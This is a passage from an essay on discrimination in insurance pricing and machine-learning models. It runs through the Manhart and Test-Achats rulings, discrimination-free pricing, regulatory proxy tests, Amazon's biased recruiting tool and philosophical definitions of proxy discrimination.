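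Moreau answers that some cases of wrongful discrimination involve only one of the three. The Swedish engineer might be such a case. Swedes in the Netherlands are not a subordinated group, but if a review left her without childcare for months, she would lose something important because of her nationality. The critics can say that a few months' delay doesn't threaten her standing as an equal, and that if it threatens the cleaner's, it does so because of the position the cleaner's group is already in. That seems right about the engineer if she can pay the nursery herself, but if she can't, she has a serious complaint that doesn't depend on how Dutch society regards Swedes.

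Even if the critics are right that the three wrongs have a single root, distinguishing them helps in deciding what to change. Deleting the citizenship indicator would not have helped a parent who couldn't understand the application. The tax administration gradually added explanations in other languages, and the Ministerie van Financiën thinks this may have helped foreign applicants meet the requirements, so that citizenship eventually stopped predicting errors.

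## Sex in insurance pricing

Women live longer than men on average and cause fewer car accidents, so an insurer can charge them different prices using accurate figures and without animus towards anyone. The Dutch officials, by contrast, used a crude indicator, and some of them showed contempt for the people it counted against. In the insurance trade, "unfair discrimination" means charging different prices to people who pose the same risk, and by that standard it is fair to charge the riskier sex more. Courts in the United States and Europe have nevertheless stopped employers and insurers from charging by sex in large parts of the market.

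### Pension contributions in Los Angeles

The main American ruling is the Supreme Court's *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department employed about 10,000 men and 2,000 women and ran its own pension fund. A man and a woman of the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly pension, but the average woman lived a few years longer and so collected more payments. To cover the difference, the department required women to contribute 14.84 per cent more than men on the same salary, which left women with less take-home pay.

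Both sides accepted the mortality figures, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the department because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" on the basis of sex. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man and get nothing back for the surcharge they had paid throughout their working lives. Aigner and Cain had compared the average pay of groups, and saw no discrimination where each group receives what its work is worth. The Court compared individuals because it thought the statute's wording required it.

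The department reasonably replied that nobody could know, while the women were paying in, which of them would die early. Unless all of them paid more, men as a group would subsidise women as a group. The Court answered that insurance is full of such subsidies. Healthy workers help to pay for the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers help to pay for the pensions of married ones. In its view, only habit makes one of these subsidies seem less fair than another. Actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races, but Congress had barred employers from classifying people by race, just as it had by sex.

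The department also argued that it based its charges on longevity, not sex. But sex was the only fact it had used to estimate how long its workers would live. The Court pointed out that part of the gap in life expectancy might come from men's heavier smoking, which looks like an innate difference in a table divided by sex.

The Court's argument about women who die early also applies to generalisations that the ruling allows. A health insurer's surcharge for smokers would be just as unfair to a smoker who never falls ill, yet nothing in the ruling forbids charging for habits. The ruling treats sex differently because Congress put it on its list of protected traits. *Manhart* therefore protects people from generalisations about certain traits, but the argument about women who die early does not explain why those traits were chosen. The Court suggested a reason when it remarked that classifying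 workers by sex tends to preserve traditional assumptions about men and women.

The ruling was narrow. An employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension she could find on the open market, where insurers charged by sex. The Court also refused to order refunds, since the fund's managers might reasonably have thought the plan lawful, and a large unexpected bill could have endangered other people's pensions. In an Arizona case, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) later ruled against employers' schemes that took the same contributions from women as from men but paid women smaller pensions. Neither ruling covered insurance that people buy for themselves.

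### What it means to treat a driver as an individual

Suppose Tom, who is 19, keeps to the speed limit and has driven for a year without a claim. His insurer charges him €1,500 because young men cost it that much on average, and charges young women €900. Tom makes the same complaint as the women in Los Angeles. He wants a price based on how he drives rather than on how other men drive.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that every decision about people generalises, much as Aigner and Cain suggested about test scores. Tom's clean year counts in his favour only because drivers with clean years tend to have fewer accidents later. If he fits a tracker that records his speed and braking, the insurer will compare his record with those of other drivers. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, gives the everyday example of a small child who has lost her mother in a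 shop, looks for someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child does nothing wrong in judging a stranger by the group he seems to belong to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schauer thinks fairness sometimes requires decision-makers to ignore accurate generalisations about real differences. Airport staff, for example, screen everybody's bags, although some passengers are much more likely than others to be carrying something dangerous. Tom could argue on similar grounds that insurers should charge men and women the same. But that argument would apply to all young men, including the reckless ones, so his own careful driving would be irrelevant to it.

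On Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which Beeghly quotes, you treat someone as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to you informs how you treat him. This includes Tom's driving record, but the information may also be statistical. Suppose young men with tracker records like Tom's cost an insurer €800 on average, and young women with the same records cost €700. An insurer that ignores Tom's record and charges him €1,500 fails to treat him as an individual. But sex still helps predict costs among drivers with the same records, so an insurer that ignores sex and charges him €750 also fails, even if Tom would be glad to pay that price.

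The definition thus favours models that use a lot of data. Someone who wants insurers to treat him as an individual has a reason to hand over his location, his shopping records and anything else that might predict an accident. The definition is also easy to satisfy for a company that has little information. A small insurer that could not afford trackers could charge Tom €1,500 on the basis of a three-question form and still satisfy it.

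Beeghly objects that the definition is too lenient and doesn't explain why treating people as individuals matters. She imagines a man who grew up in an isolated sect and who, from a passing bus, sees gay protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. He has no reasonable access to better information, so by the definition he treats them as individuals. And if Fatima ignores relevant information about a cup in her cupboard, she fails to treat the cup as an individual, but nobody thinks she has wronged it. Something about people must explain why they can complain of such treatment. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that equality can be a reason to ignore individual differences, so he need not think the €800 price is the right one.

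Eidelson (2020) supplies the missing explanation by distinguishing two senses of "treating people as individuals." In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, as a town does with dogs when it tests each one for aggression instead of banning certain breeds. In the thicker sense, it means respecting people as autonomous, which dogs are not. People partly shape who they are through their choices, so anyone judging them should give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of those choices. Eidelson adds that predictions about what people will choose should not belittle their capacity to choose. A prediction that young men will crash more often does not belittle that capacity, since any one of them may still drive carefully.

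Tom's year of careful driving is the kind of evidence Eidelson has in mind. An insurer that has the tracker record but charges by sex alone treats him as if he had no character of his own. An insurer that uses both the record and his sex does not, because Eidelson's account doesn't require anyone to ignore a relevant trait. The *Manhart* opinion rejected treating people as "simply components" of a sexual class, and later Supreme Court rulings on race repeated the phrase. Eidelson thinks the word "simply" implies a false choice, since one can consider both a person's group and her choices. The Los Angeles department might have satisfied Eidelson, but not the Court, if it had asked its workers whether they smoked and charged by both smoking and sex.

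The account gives Tom the least protection on the day he passes his driving test, when he most needs it. He has no driving record yet, so an insurer that charges him the average for young men ignores nothing he has done. It is also unclear how much weight it is reasonable to give his record once he has one. If his tracker record reduced his price by only €50, he could fairly ask whether the insurer had taken his driving seriously.

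Jorgensen connects the right with the idea that citizens should be able to foresee which facts will count against them and act to avoid them. This rules out treating unchosen traits as evidence of law-breaking. Tom can choose to drive more slowly but can't choose his sex. Jorgensen is writing about policing, though, and charging someone a high premium isn't accusing them of a crime. If the principle applied to insurance, it would also forbid pricing by age, and life insurers could hardly take account of inherited disease.

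### A defence of charging by sex

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that a trait such as sex may count for or against people if it actually predicts the outcome, even without causing it. He points out that hardly anyone considers higher premiums for young drivers unjustified age discrimination, because they reflect a difference in claims. It isn't obvious to him why insurers shouldn't use sex as one predictor among many. He also thinks that lists of protected traits don't explain well what is wrong with discrimination. The lists cover the groups that have suffered most from discrimination, so using them to define it is circular.

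Hinsch's own test of a fair procedure is whether its predictions are equally reliable for every group. If the insurer has many records of young women and few of young men, its predictions may be less reliable for Tom than for his sister, which would give him a complaint. If they are equally reliable, the procedure treats him fairly even though he is more careful than most of the people it compares him with, because any imperfect procedure will be wrong about somebody.

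Hinsch assesses the burden of a pricing procedure separately from its fairness, because a fair procedure can still impose an unjust burden. A premium of €1,500 may be a nuisance for a student whose parents pay it, while an apprentice who needs a car to get to work may lose his job over it. He holds that the burden must be reasonable for the people it hurts most and must not add to an unjust distribution of income or opportunities. He doesn't think philosophy can determine how large a burden is too large, and leaves that to common sense and a fair political process. His defence of charging by sex is therefore weaker than it first appears, since a parliament that decided young men's premiums kept too many of them out of work could forbid the practice on his own principles.

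The philosopher Clinton Castro raises a puzzle that makes it harder to say what could be wrong with an accurate generalisation. Courts use risk scores that reproduce old patterns of wrongful discrimination, because the scores are based on records that contain those patterns. Yet the records support the resulting judgments well. The puzzle is to explain why these judgments are wrong without condemning ordinary statistical inferences that everyone accepts. One natural solution is to blame the injustice behind the data. On that solution, Tom has no complaint about his premium, which is also well evidenced, because no history of injustice made young men dangerous drivers. The women in Los Angeles have no complaint either, since nobody wronged women by making them live longer.

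Most of these views give Tom a complaint only when the insurer ignores his driving or predicts it badly. They give him no complaint against the use of sex itself, at least when the insurer also uses better information. I think this is a reason to doubt that the right to be treated as an individual can justify a ban on sex-based prices. A ban needs an argument about equality between the sexes, which is what the European judges relied on.

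### The European ruling and what happened to prices

In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ended sex-based premiums in Europe. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, had challenged a Belgian law that let life insurers charge men and women differently. The law relied on an exception in a 2004 EU directive on equal treatment. The directive generally barred insurers from letting a customer's sex affect premiums or benefits, but the exception, which had no end date, let member states keep sex-based prices where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

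The Court reasoned that the EU's legislators had set out to achieve equal prices for men and women, and had treated the two as being in comparable situations. It held that an exception that could last indefinitely worked against that aim and was incompatible with the guarantee of equality between the sexes in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the exception lapsed on 21 December 2012. The Court did not dispute the statistics or discuss people who differ from the average of their sex. Its argument depends on a premise that insurers had always denied, that men and women are in comparable situations even when their risks differ. The Court took this premise from the directive without arguing for it.

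Unlike *Manhart*, the ruling applied to insurance that people buy for themselves, including car insurance. Hinsch writes that women now pay the same as men even though women cause fewer accidents. That is true for a man and a woman who give the same answers on the form. But in Britain, men were still paying more than women on average in 2017, more than four years after the change. British insurers set prices partly by the make and type of car and whether the owner has modified it, and men and women choose different cars. The averages don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to riskier cars and how much is due to cars revealing their owners' sex.

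### How a blind model rebuilds sex

A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose men cost an insurer 120 a year on average and women cost it 80. The insurer's customers are builders and nurses, in equal numbers. Nine in ten of the builders are men, and nine in ten of the nurses are women. Trade has no effect of its own on claims, so a male nurse costs as much as a male builder.

The law forbids the insurer to use sex, so it trains a blind model on trade and past claims. The model predicts an average cost of 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 80 = 116 for builders and 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 80 = 84 for nurses, and the insurer charges these amounts. The difference of 32 between the trades comes entirely from sex, and is most of the original difference of 40 between men and women. If the insurer adds the type of car and a few hobbies, and these identify a group of customers who are 99 per cent male, their price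 rises to 119.6.

The ban has helped some people and hurt others. A male nurse now pays 84 although he costs the insurer 120. A female builder pays 116 although she costs 80, and she would have paid 80 if the insurer had openly charged by sex. Although she chose her trade, and Eidelson's account gives weight to choices, that choice is not evidence of how she drives. It raises her price only because most other builders are men.

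If we extend Hinsch's test from yes-or-no decisions to prices, it surprisingly favours pricing by sex here. Among customers who pay 116, the men cost 120 and the women cost 80, so the price is less accurate for women. Charging men 120 and women 80 would remove the discrepancy. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court asked whether a person would have been treated differently but for her sex. The blind model does better by that standard, because the female builder would pay the same if she were a man and still a builder. As with Mara's postcode, the answer changes if we let her trade change along with her sex. Whether trade is a proxy for sex here also depends on the definition of a proxy, which philosophers dispute.

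### Averaging over the sexes

In 2022 the actuarial researchers Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich proposed what they call a discrimination-free price. It starts from the expected claims of a customer with features x and sex d, written μ(x, d). A blind model in effect averages this figure over the sexes, weighting each by how common it is among people with the same features:

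blind price = μ(x, man) · P(man | x) + μ(x, woman) · P(woman | x)

The weights are the source of the trouble, because P(man | x) is a guess at the customer's sex. Lindholm and his co-authors replace them with the shares of men and women in the whole population of customers:

discrimination-free price = μ(x, man) · P(man) + μ(x, woman) · P(woman)

Half of the customers in the example are men, so both trades pay 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 100.

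| Customer | Expected claims | Blind price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | 120 | 116 | 100 |
| Female builder | 80 | 116 | 100 |
| Male nurse | 120 | 84 | 100 |
| Female nurse | 80 | 84 | 100 |

The method can still leave men and women paying different amounts on average. Suppose builders drive more, which adds 20 to the claims of each builder, man or woman. Under a blind model, builders would then pay 136 and nurses 84, a difference of 52. The discrimination-free prices are 120 and 100, and the remaining difference of 20 comes from builders' extra driving. Men would still pay 118 on average and women 102, because more men are builders. The method removes the guess about sex, but someone who objects to indirect discrimination may still object to the result.

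To use the formula, an insurer needs the sex of enough past customers to estimate the claims of men and women separately. It doesn't need to know a new customer's sex, since everyone with the same features pays the same price. A rule that stopped insurers from recording sex would therefore prevent them from removing its influence. Most insurers already record sex, but few know their customers' race, and people may reasonably hesitate to disclose it.

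The discrimination-free price is also less accurate than the blind price. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between each customer's price and expected claims. In the first version of the example, charging by sex gives an error of 0. The blind price is off by 4 for nine builders in ten and by 36 for the tenth, so its error is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 1,296 = 144. The error for nurses is the same. The discrimination-free price is off by 20 for everybody, which gives an error of 400.

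Competition can make this error expensive. If a rival uses a blind model and offers nurses a price of 84, they will leave the insurer that charges them 100. That insurer keeps the builders, who pay 100 but cost 116 on average, so it loses an average of 16 on each. An insurer is unlikely to adopt the discrimination-free price if its rivals don't, so a regulator who wants it would have to impose it on the whole market.

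The premiums may also fail to cover the claims when the gap in cost between men and women differs by trade. Suppose male builders cost 130, male nurses cost 100, and women cost 80 in both trades. The formula sets prices of 105 for builders and 90 for nurses, an average of 97.5, but the average customer costs 103.5. The insurer would have to raise all its prices by about 6 per cent to break even.

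### Testing insurers for proxies

Regulators in Colorado and New York have instead asked insurers to test the results of their models. Colorado's insurance division published a draft rule in 2023 that would have life insurers estimate applicants' race and compare what different groups pay. In guidance issued in 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers to check whether their models disproportionately affect a protected group and whether there is a legitimate explanation, and to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

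Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, express the regulators' ideas as two statistical tests. One asks whether groups pay the same after allowing for the risk factors that the regulator accepts as legitimate. An auditor fits a regression, a formula that splits the price into a contribution from each factor:

price = constant + β · (group) + γ · (legitimate factors)

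The coefficient β is the gap that remains between the groups. Colorado's draft sets a margin of 5 per cent of the price. Huang and Hooker also require the ratio of the groups' prices to stay above 0.80, a conventional threshold for adverse impact.

The other test is for proxies. The auditor picks a suspect factor, such as trade, and runs the regression twice, first without the protected trait (here, sex) and then with it. If the coefficient on trade shrinks when sex is added, the original coefficient reflected some of the influence of sex. Huang and Hooker flag the factor if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10 per cent of the original coefficient.

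Both tests depend a good deal on the auditor's choices, as the example of the builders and nurses shows. Under the blind model, men pay 112.8 on average and women 87.2. The gap of 25.6 is far above the 5 per cent margin, and the ratio is 0.77, so the insurer fails the first test. But if the regulator accepts trade as a legitimate factor, the gap disappears and the insurer passes without changing anything, because men and women in the same trade already pay the same price.

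The result of the proxy test depends on which outcome the auditor chooses. With claims as the outcome, the coefficient on trade falls from 32 to 0 when sex is added to the regression, so the test catches the proxy. With the blind model's prices as the outcome, the coefficient stays at 32 because trade alone determines the price, so the test misses the proxy. Huang and Hooker allow either outcome. In a real audit of prices, the coefficient can still shift because insurers use factors that the auditor has left out, but auditing claims is the safer way to find this kind of proxy.

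Huang and Hooker cite earlier findings that a fair model of costs doesn't guarantee fair prices, since companies also adjust prices to what customers will tolerate. This is a good reason to examine prices as well. They also want to reverse the burden of proof. In an ordinary significance test, an insurer passes unless the data show a gap, so it can pass just because the sample is small. Under their procedure, it passes only if the data show that the gap is within the permitted margin. If the sample is too small to tell, the auditor has to collect more data.

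The audit applied the tests to prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted across 923 postal areas for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean record and a Toyota Camry. Because the customer was always a woman, the audit could examine only race, which it did by comparing areas where at least half the residents were not white with the rest. After adjusting for average claims in each area and for whether it was in Chicago, the audit found that quotes were between $34 and $158 a year higher in the minority areas. All 34 insurers failed the first test.

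The results of the proxy test depended on how its uncertainty was calculated. Auditors usually treat the two regressions as independent, but both use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. Ignoring this exaggerates the uncertainty. With the usual formula, the test flagged no insurers. With the corrected formula, Huang and Hooker report a significant shift for all 34, although they say elsewhere in the paper that the correction changed the result for 17. Sixteen insurers exceeded the 10 per cent threshold.

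When the news organisation ProPublica analysed the same quotes earlier, the insurance industry objected that average claims in an area are a poor measure of the risk a particular company takes on there. Huang and Hooker accept that their audit illustrates a method and can't prove wrongdoing by any one insurer. The companies' own claims records would help show how much of the gap reflects risk, and would let an auditor run the proxy test on claims.

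## The recruiting model that marked down women's colleges

Huang and Hooker had to define a proxy before they could test insurers for proxies, and other people would define it differently. Amazon built and later abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down graduates of women's colleges, and this case is useful for comparing the definitions. Almost everyone who discusses it agrees that marking down these graduates was a way of marking down women, but they disagree about why it counts as one.

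Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team of about a dozen at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models rated résumés from one to five stars. The team trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models took account of about 50,000 terms. They learned to give little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and to favour résumés with verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

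By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to ignore these terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other ways to sort applicants. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. The models had also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random. According to the sources, recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations, so nobody knows whether the penalty kept any woman from getting a job.

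Dastin does not report what outcome the models were predicting. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman presumes that few of Amazon's engineers had attended the two colleges, so that a search for résumés like theirs would pass over the colleges' graduates. A model can also learn such a penalty from past hiring decisions, even if the data does not record sex. Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied to a company, which hired 10 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women. A hundred of the women had attended a women's college, and the company hired five of them, the same share as of the other women. A model trained on these decisions, with data on college but not sex, would mark the college down because 5 per cent of its graduates were hired, compared with 9 per cent of all other applicants.

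### How closely the feature fits the trait

Under the simplest definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected trait. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses this definition and notes that a first name can reveal someone's sex by itself, while a browsing history reveals it through a combination of clues. Because correlation comes in degrees, the definition needs a cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it must also specify whether most people with the feature have to have the trait or most people with the trait have to have the feature.

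In the hiring example, every graduate of a women's college is a woman, but only 5 per cent of the women are graduates of one. You can infer almost nothing about the sex of an applicant who did not attend such a college, because 19 per cent of those applicants are women, against 20 per cent of the whole pool. With postcodes, the link can be equally strong, but imperfect, in both directions. Suppose Mara's town has two districts of equal size, and her minority makes up 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. Then 80 per cent of the minority live in the first district.

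To a woman who loses a star because of her college, it matters that the penalty never affects men. Someone who wants Amazon to hire more women will care more about the share of women it affects, and may consider it minor because it leaves 95 per cent of them alone. Weak preferences for certain verbs could do far more to keep women out. The US Supreme Court also considered how much of a group was affected when it declined to treat a hiring preference for veterans as a preference for men. Although nearly all veterans were men, the Court relied partly on the fact that many men were not veterans.

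Even a feature that picks out one group almost perfectly may be useful to the decision-maker for a reason that has nothing to do with that group.

### Why the feature is useful

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, therefore ask why a feature is useful. Their definition of proxy discrimination requires a rule that does not mention the protected trait but disproportionately harms people who have it. The rule must also be useful to whoever applies it "at least in part" because of that disproportionate harm.

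Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to make genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers, more available to African Americans. Its members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk. But Prince and Schwarcz deny that it is a proxy for race, although the higher price may well fall mostly on Black customers. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race, at least if income and access to healthcare explain any remaining racial differences in life expectancy. A test of how closely membership correlates with each trait could easily give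 the opposite result, since membership probably correlates more closely with race than with rare genetic variants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Hellman's *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) both restate the definition more strongly, so that a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* because it correlates with the trait. Both then object that a postcode would not count as a proxy for race in lending, because it also reflects wealth and income and would help to predict default even among people of the same race. This looks like a serious failure of the definition, since refusing loans by postcode is the standard example of proxy discrimination.

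Invented default rates for Mara's town show how much depends on the one word:

| District | Minority | Majority | All residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (four-fifths minority) | 14% | 9% | 13% |
| North (one-fifth minority) | 11% | 6% | 7% |

In a blind model, the gap between the districts is 6 percentage points. Among people of the same group it is 3 points, so half of the postcode's usefulness comes from its link with the minority. That is enough to make the postcode a proxy on the wording that Prince and Schwarcz use. The postcode objection applies only to the stronger wording, which requires that a proxy be useful only because of its link with the group. The postcode fails that test because half of its usefulness would survive if the bank controlled for group membership.

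The weaker wording has the opposite problem, because almost anything that correlates with the minority, including income, will owe some small part of its usefulness to that link. Prince and Schwarcz narrow the definition by adding that unintentional proxy discrimination occurs when the trait carries information that permissible data can't capture more directly. Suppose the minority's higher default rate is entirely due to smaller savings. If the bank adds savings to its model, group membership no longer helps predict default, so its link to the group can't make the postcode useful. If the bank has no data on savings, the postcode partly stands in for group membership. The same postcode may be a proxy at one bank and not at another, because Prince and Schwarcz are defining a kind of decision rather than a property of postcodes.

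In the hiring example, women's colleges count as a proxy for sex even under the stronger test, because their graduates did exactly as well as other women. Prince (2020), in slides for American insurance legislators, describes a similar case in which a car insurer predicts claims from whether a customer shops at a men's clothing store. But suppose the hiring company had hired graduates of women's colleges less often than other women because fewer of them had studied engineering. The college would then keep some predictive value after the auditor controlled for sex, so it would fail the stronger test. It would be odd if the college no longer counted as a proxy for sex just because its graduates had a slightly worse record.

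### Intentions

A firm can also meet Prince and Schwarcz's second condition on purpose. Financial firms once refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, which was useful to them because it excluded Black people. Hellman finds a narrower view in US constitutional law, under which a feature is a proxy only if someone chooses it to select people with the trait.

On the intention view, the college was not a proxy for sex, because nobody at Amazon chose to penalize women's colleges. It still would not be one if the engineers had found the penalty, regretted it and kept it for accuracy. Hellman remarks that, on this view, machine learning would have hardly any proxies left. The intention view follows naturally from the motivational reading of "because" and, like that reading, it settles the disputed cases in advance.

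### Past injustice

Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a historical definition, under which a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the trait because of past discrimination or injustice. Postcodes qualify, because housing discrimination and segregation helped to sort people into neighbourhoods by race. Women's colleges plausibly qualify too, since many exist because other colleges would not admit women. The Facebook group does not qualify, because people with a hereditary risk of cancer would want to meet others in the same position even in a society that had never mistreated anyone over their genes.

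The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson goes further in her 2025 paper "The Hard Proxy Problem: Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional". The first "intentional" means "on purpose", and the second is philosophers' term for being about something, as a map is about a town. According to York University's summary, *Cognitive Science Speaker Series talk examines 'The Proxy Problem' in machine learning*, Johnson rejects theories that demand too much thought from the people involved and those that reduce proxies to correlations. She asks instead what a feature represents when an algorithm uses it.

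Johnson's answer borrows from the philosophy of mind the idea that what a representation is about depends partly on its surroundings and history. A photograph shows Ann and not her identical twin because Ann stood in front of the camera. Similarly, Johnson argues that a feature represents a protected group if and only if it depends in the right way on discriminatory practices against that group. In Hellman's summary, a chain of causes must begin with acts of discrimination and explain why the feature picks out the people it does. The feature does not have to correlate with membership in the group today.

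Suppose banks refused for decades to lend in the district where Mara's minority lived. The houses decayed, the minority gradually left and poor members of the majority moved in. A new model marks the postcode down because loans there still go bad more often. Hardly any of the residents now belong to the minority, but the model picks them out because of what banks once did to the minority. On Johnson's view, the postcode would still be a proxy for the minority. This makes sense as a claim about representation, because a photograph of Ann still shows Ann after she has left town. It is less helpful for working out whom the bank is discriminating against today, since the minority may lose nothing when the bank refuses loans there.

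Hellman objects that Johnson's view is likely to miss the Facebook group, just as Hellman's own earlier definition did. She also objects to the method. Johnson sets out to describe what proxies are, but tests her theory on whether cases feel morally dubious, assuming that a dubious case must involve a robust link between the feature and the protected group. Johnson admits that this is fallible. Hellman suspects that such feelings are instead about whether we *ought* to treat the feature as if it were the trait.

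### What the word is for

Hellman thinks this second question is the one people care about. In her view, "proxy" has several descriptive meanings in ordinary use (statistical, historical and intentional), and none can be shown to be the correct one. When we ask whether a women's college is a proxy for sex, we want to know whether penalizing an applicant for attending one should need as strong a justification as penalizing her for being a woman. If it should, the penalty may still be justified, because even open distinctions by sex sometimes are.

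Whether something counts as a proxy depends on the context. In a club that allows proxy voting, Sarah makes Paul her proxy by signing a form, even if his opinions don't correlate with hers. If the club's president could appoint anyone to vote in Sarah's place, the rules might call that person her proxy, but we would have no reason to treat the vote as hers, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice. For discrimination, Hellman says, the answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits. She prefers the causal reading of "because", and thinks that sex and race deserve protection because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature is therefore a proxy, in the sense relevant to discrimination, if the protected trait is among the causes of the treatment and using the feature expresses much the same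 thing as using the trait.

On this view, attending Wellesley, the women's college Hellman uses as her example, is clearly a proxy for sex. (Dastin's sources did not name the real colleges.) Wellesley is widely known to be a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same as excluding women. The postcode is a closer case. It is very different from race, but refusing loans by neighbourhood has a well-known racial history, and people's awareness of that history affects what such a refusal means now. Her third case is a university that favours applicants whose parents have no degree, to admit more Black and Latino students. On the intention view, the parents' education is a proxy for race. Hellman says it is not, because the preference is much less likely to express contempt for anyone.

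Her account is weakest on the features most typical of machine learning. Few people would hear an insult to women in a preference for the word "executed". If a tool put great weight on fifty such words and gave most of the jobs to men as a result, none of the words would be a proxy in Hellman's sense. She can say that developers would still need to justify the tool's unequal effect, as they would for any rule with an indirect effect, but she thinks that test is much easier to pass. Developers could then replace a penalty whose meaning people recognise with one that nobody can interpret, and have to pass only the easier test.

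### When the feature and the trait coincide

A height rule would be a perfect proxy for sex if it excluded every woman and no man. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen put such rules in a separate category, which they call "non-direct" discrimination. An ordinary indirect rule also burdens women more than men, but it spares some women or burdens some men.

The philosophers Benjamin Davies and Thomas Douglas consider perfect proxies in criminal sentencing. The designers of a traditional risk score can leave race off their list of variables. But a learning procedure without access to race might construct a perfect proxy for it from the other data, and leaving race out would then not weaken the link between race and the scores, including the mistaken ones. Davies and Douglas argue that on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, such a tool would probably be worse than a traditional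 one.

The theories from the Dutch benefits case have different implications for a perfect proxy. If discrimination is wrong because it harms people, replacing race with a perfect proxy makes no important difference, because the same people get the same scores and serve the same sentences. If it is wrong because it shows disrespect, a developer who left race out in good faith is in a better moral position than one who included it, at least until she finds out what her model has done. If it is wrong because of what it expresses, using two hundred innocent-looking facts may express nothing until someone publishes that together they stand in for race.

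Controlling for the trait also doesn't work when the proxy is perfect. To learn whether a women's college predicts anything apart from sex, an auditor can compare its graduates with other women. If all women and no men had attended such a college, there would be nobody to compare them with, and no regression could separate the effect of the college from the effect of sex. Perfect proxies are rare in real data, but a combination of features can come close, as trade, cars and hobbies did for the sex of the insurer's customers.

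### Causal diagrams

Some computer scientists hope to do better by asking what would happen if someone changed the feature or the trait. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) argue that the usual fairness criteria can't determine whether a model discriminates, because they use only the statistical pattern among traits, features, predictions and outcomes, and different causes can produce the same pattern.

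A diagram of how sex can affect the score has "sex" on the left, "college" and "verbs" in the middle, and "score" on the right. Arrows run from sex to college, because women's colleges admit women, and from sex to verbs, because men and women tend to write differently about their work. Arrows also run from college and verbs to the score. No arrow runs directly from sex to the score, because the model isn't given the applicant's sex.

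For Kilbertus and co-authors, a proxy is something downstream of the trait that correlates with it and should not affect the prediction. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives first names as an example and states the criterion formally. A model is free of proxy discrimination based on a feature P if, for any two values p and p′ of that feature,

P(prediction | do(P = p)) = P(prediction | do(P = p′))

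The "do" means that we set the feature by hand without changing anything that causes it. Suppose a tool starts everyone at four stars and takes off one star for a women's college and half a star for a résumé without verbs like "executed". Anna loses stars for both and gets 2.5. If we replace her college with a mixed one and change nothing else, she gets 3.5, so the tool discriminates by proxy. If an edit like Amazon's removes the college penalty, she gets 3.5 either way and the tool passes the test.

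Counterfactual fairness, as defined by Matt Kusner and colleagues, requires Anna's score to be what it would have been if she had been a man. Everything her sex influenced changes too, and everything else about her stays the same. Suppose that as a man she would have gone to a mixed college and written "executed". Her score would then have been 4, so the edited tool still treats her unfairly by half a star, which is what Dastin's sources were worried about.

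Kilbertus's criterion tests one suspected route at a time, and someone has to name each one. Kusner's also catches routes that nobody suspected, but it rules out some that many people would accept. If sex influences what people study, a tool that looks at degrees will fail Kusner's criterion even when the job really requires an engineering degree. Kilbertus and co-authors let the analyst exempt certain features, which they call resolving variables. Somebody still has to decide which features deserve the exemption, because the diagram doesn't show that.

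Chockler and Halpern (2021) point out that a proxy can be a cause of the trait rather than an effect of it. For example, the religion of someone's parents is a good proxy for her own and also a cause of it. Postcodes may work in the same way, since Mara's parents passed on both their group membership and, if she never moved, their address. Chockler and Halpern propose treating every direct or indirect cause of a protected trait as protected too. The list could become long, since a person's religion may also depend on where her grandparents lived.

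### Features that may be part of the trait

All these diagrams draw the trait and the feature as separate boxes. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* observes that every proposed definition of a racial proxy assumes something about how race and the proxy are related. Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that it is a mistake to assume the two are separate.

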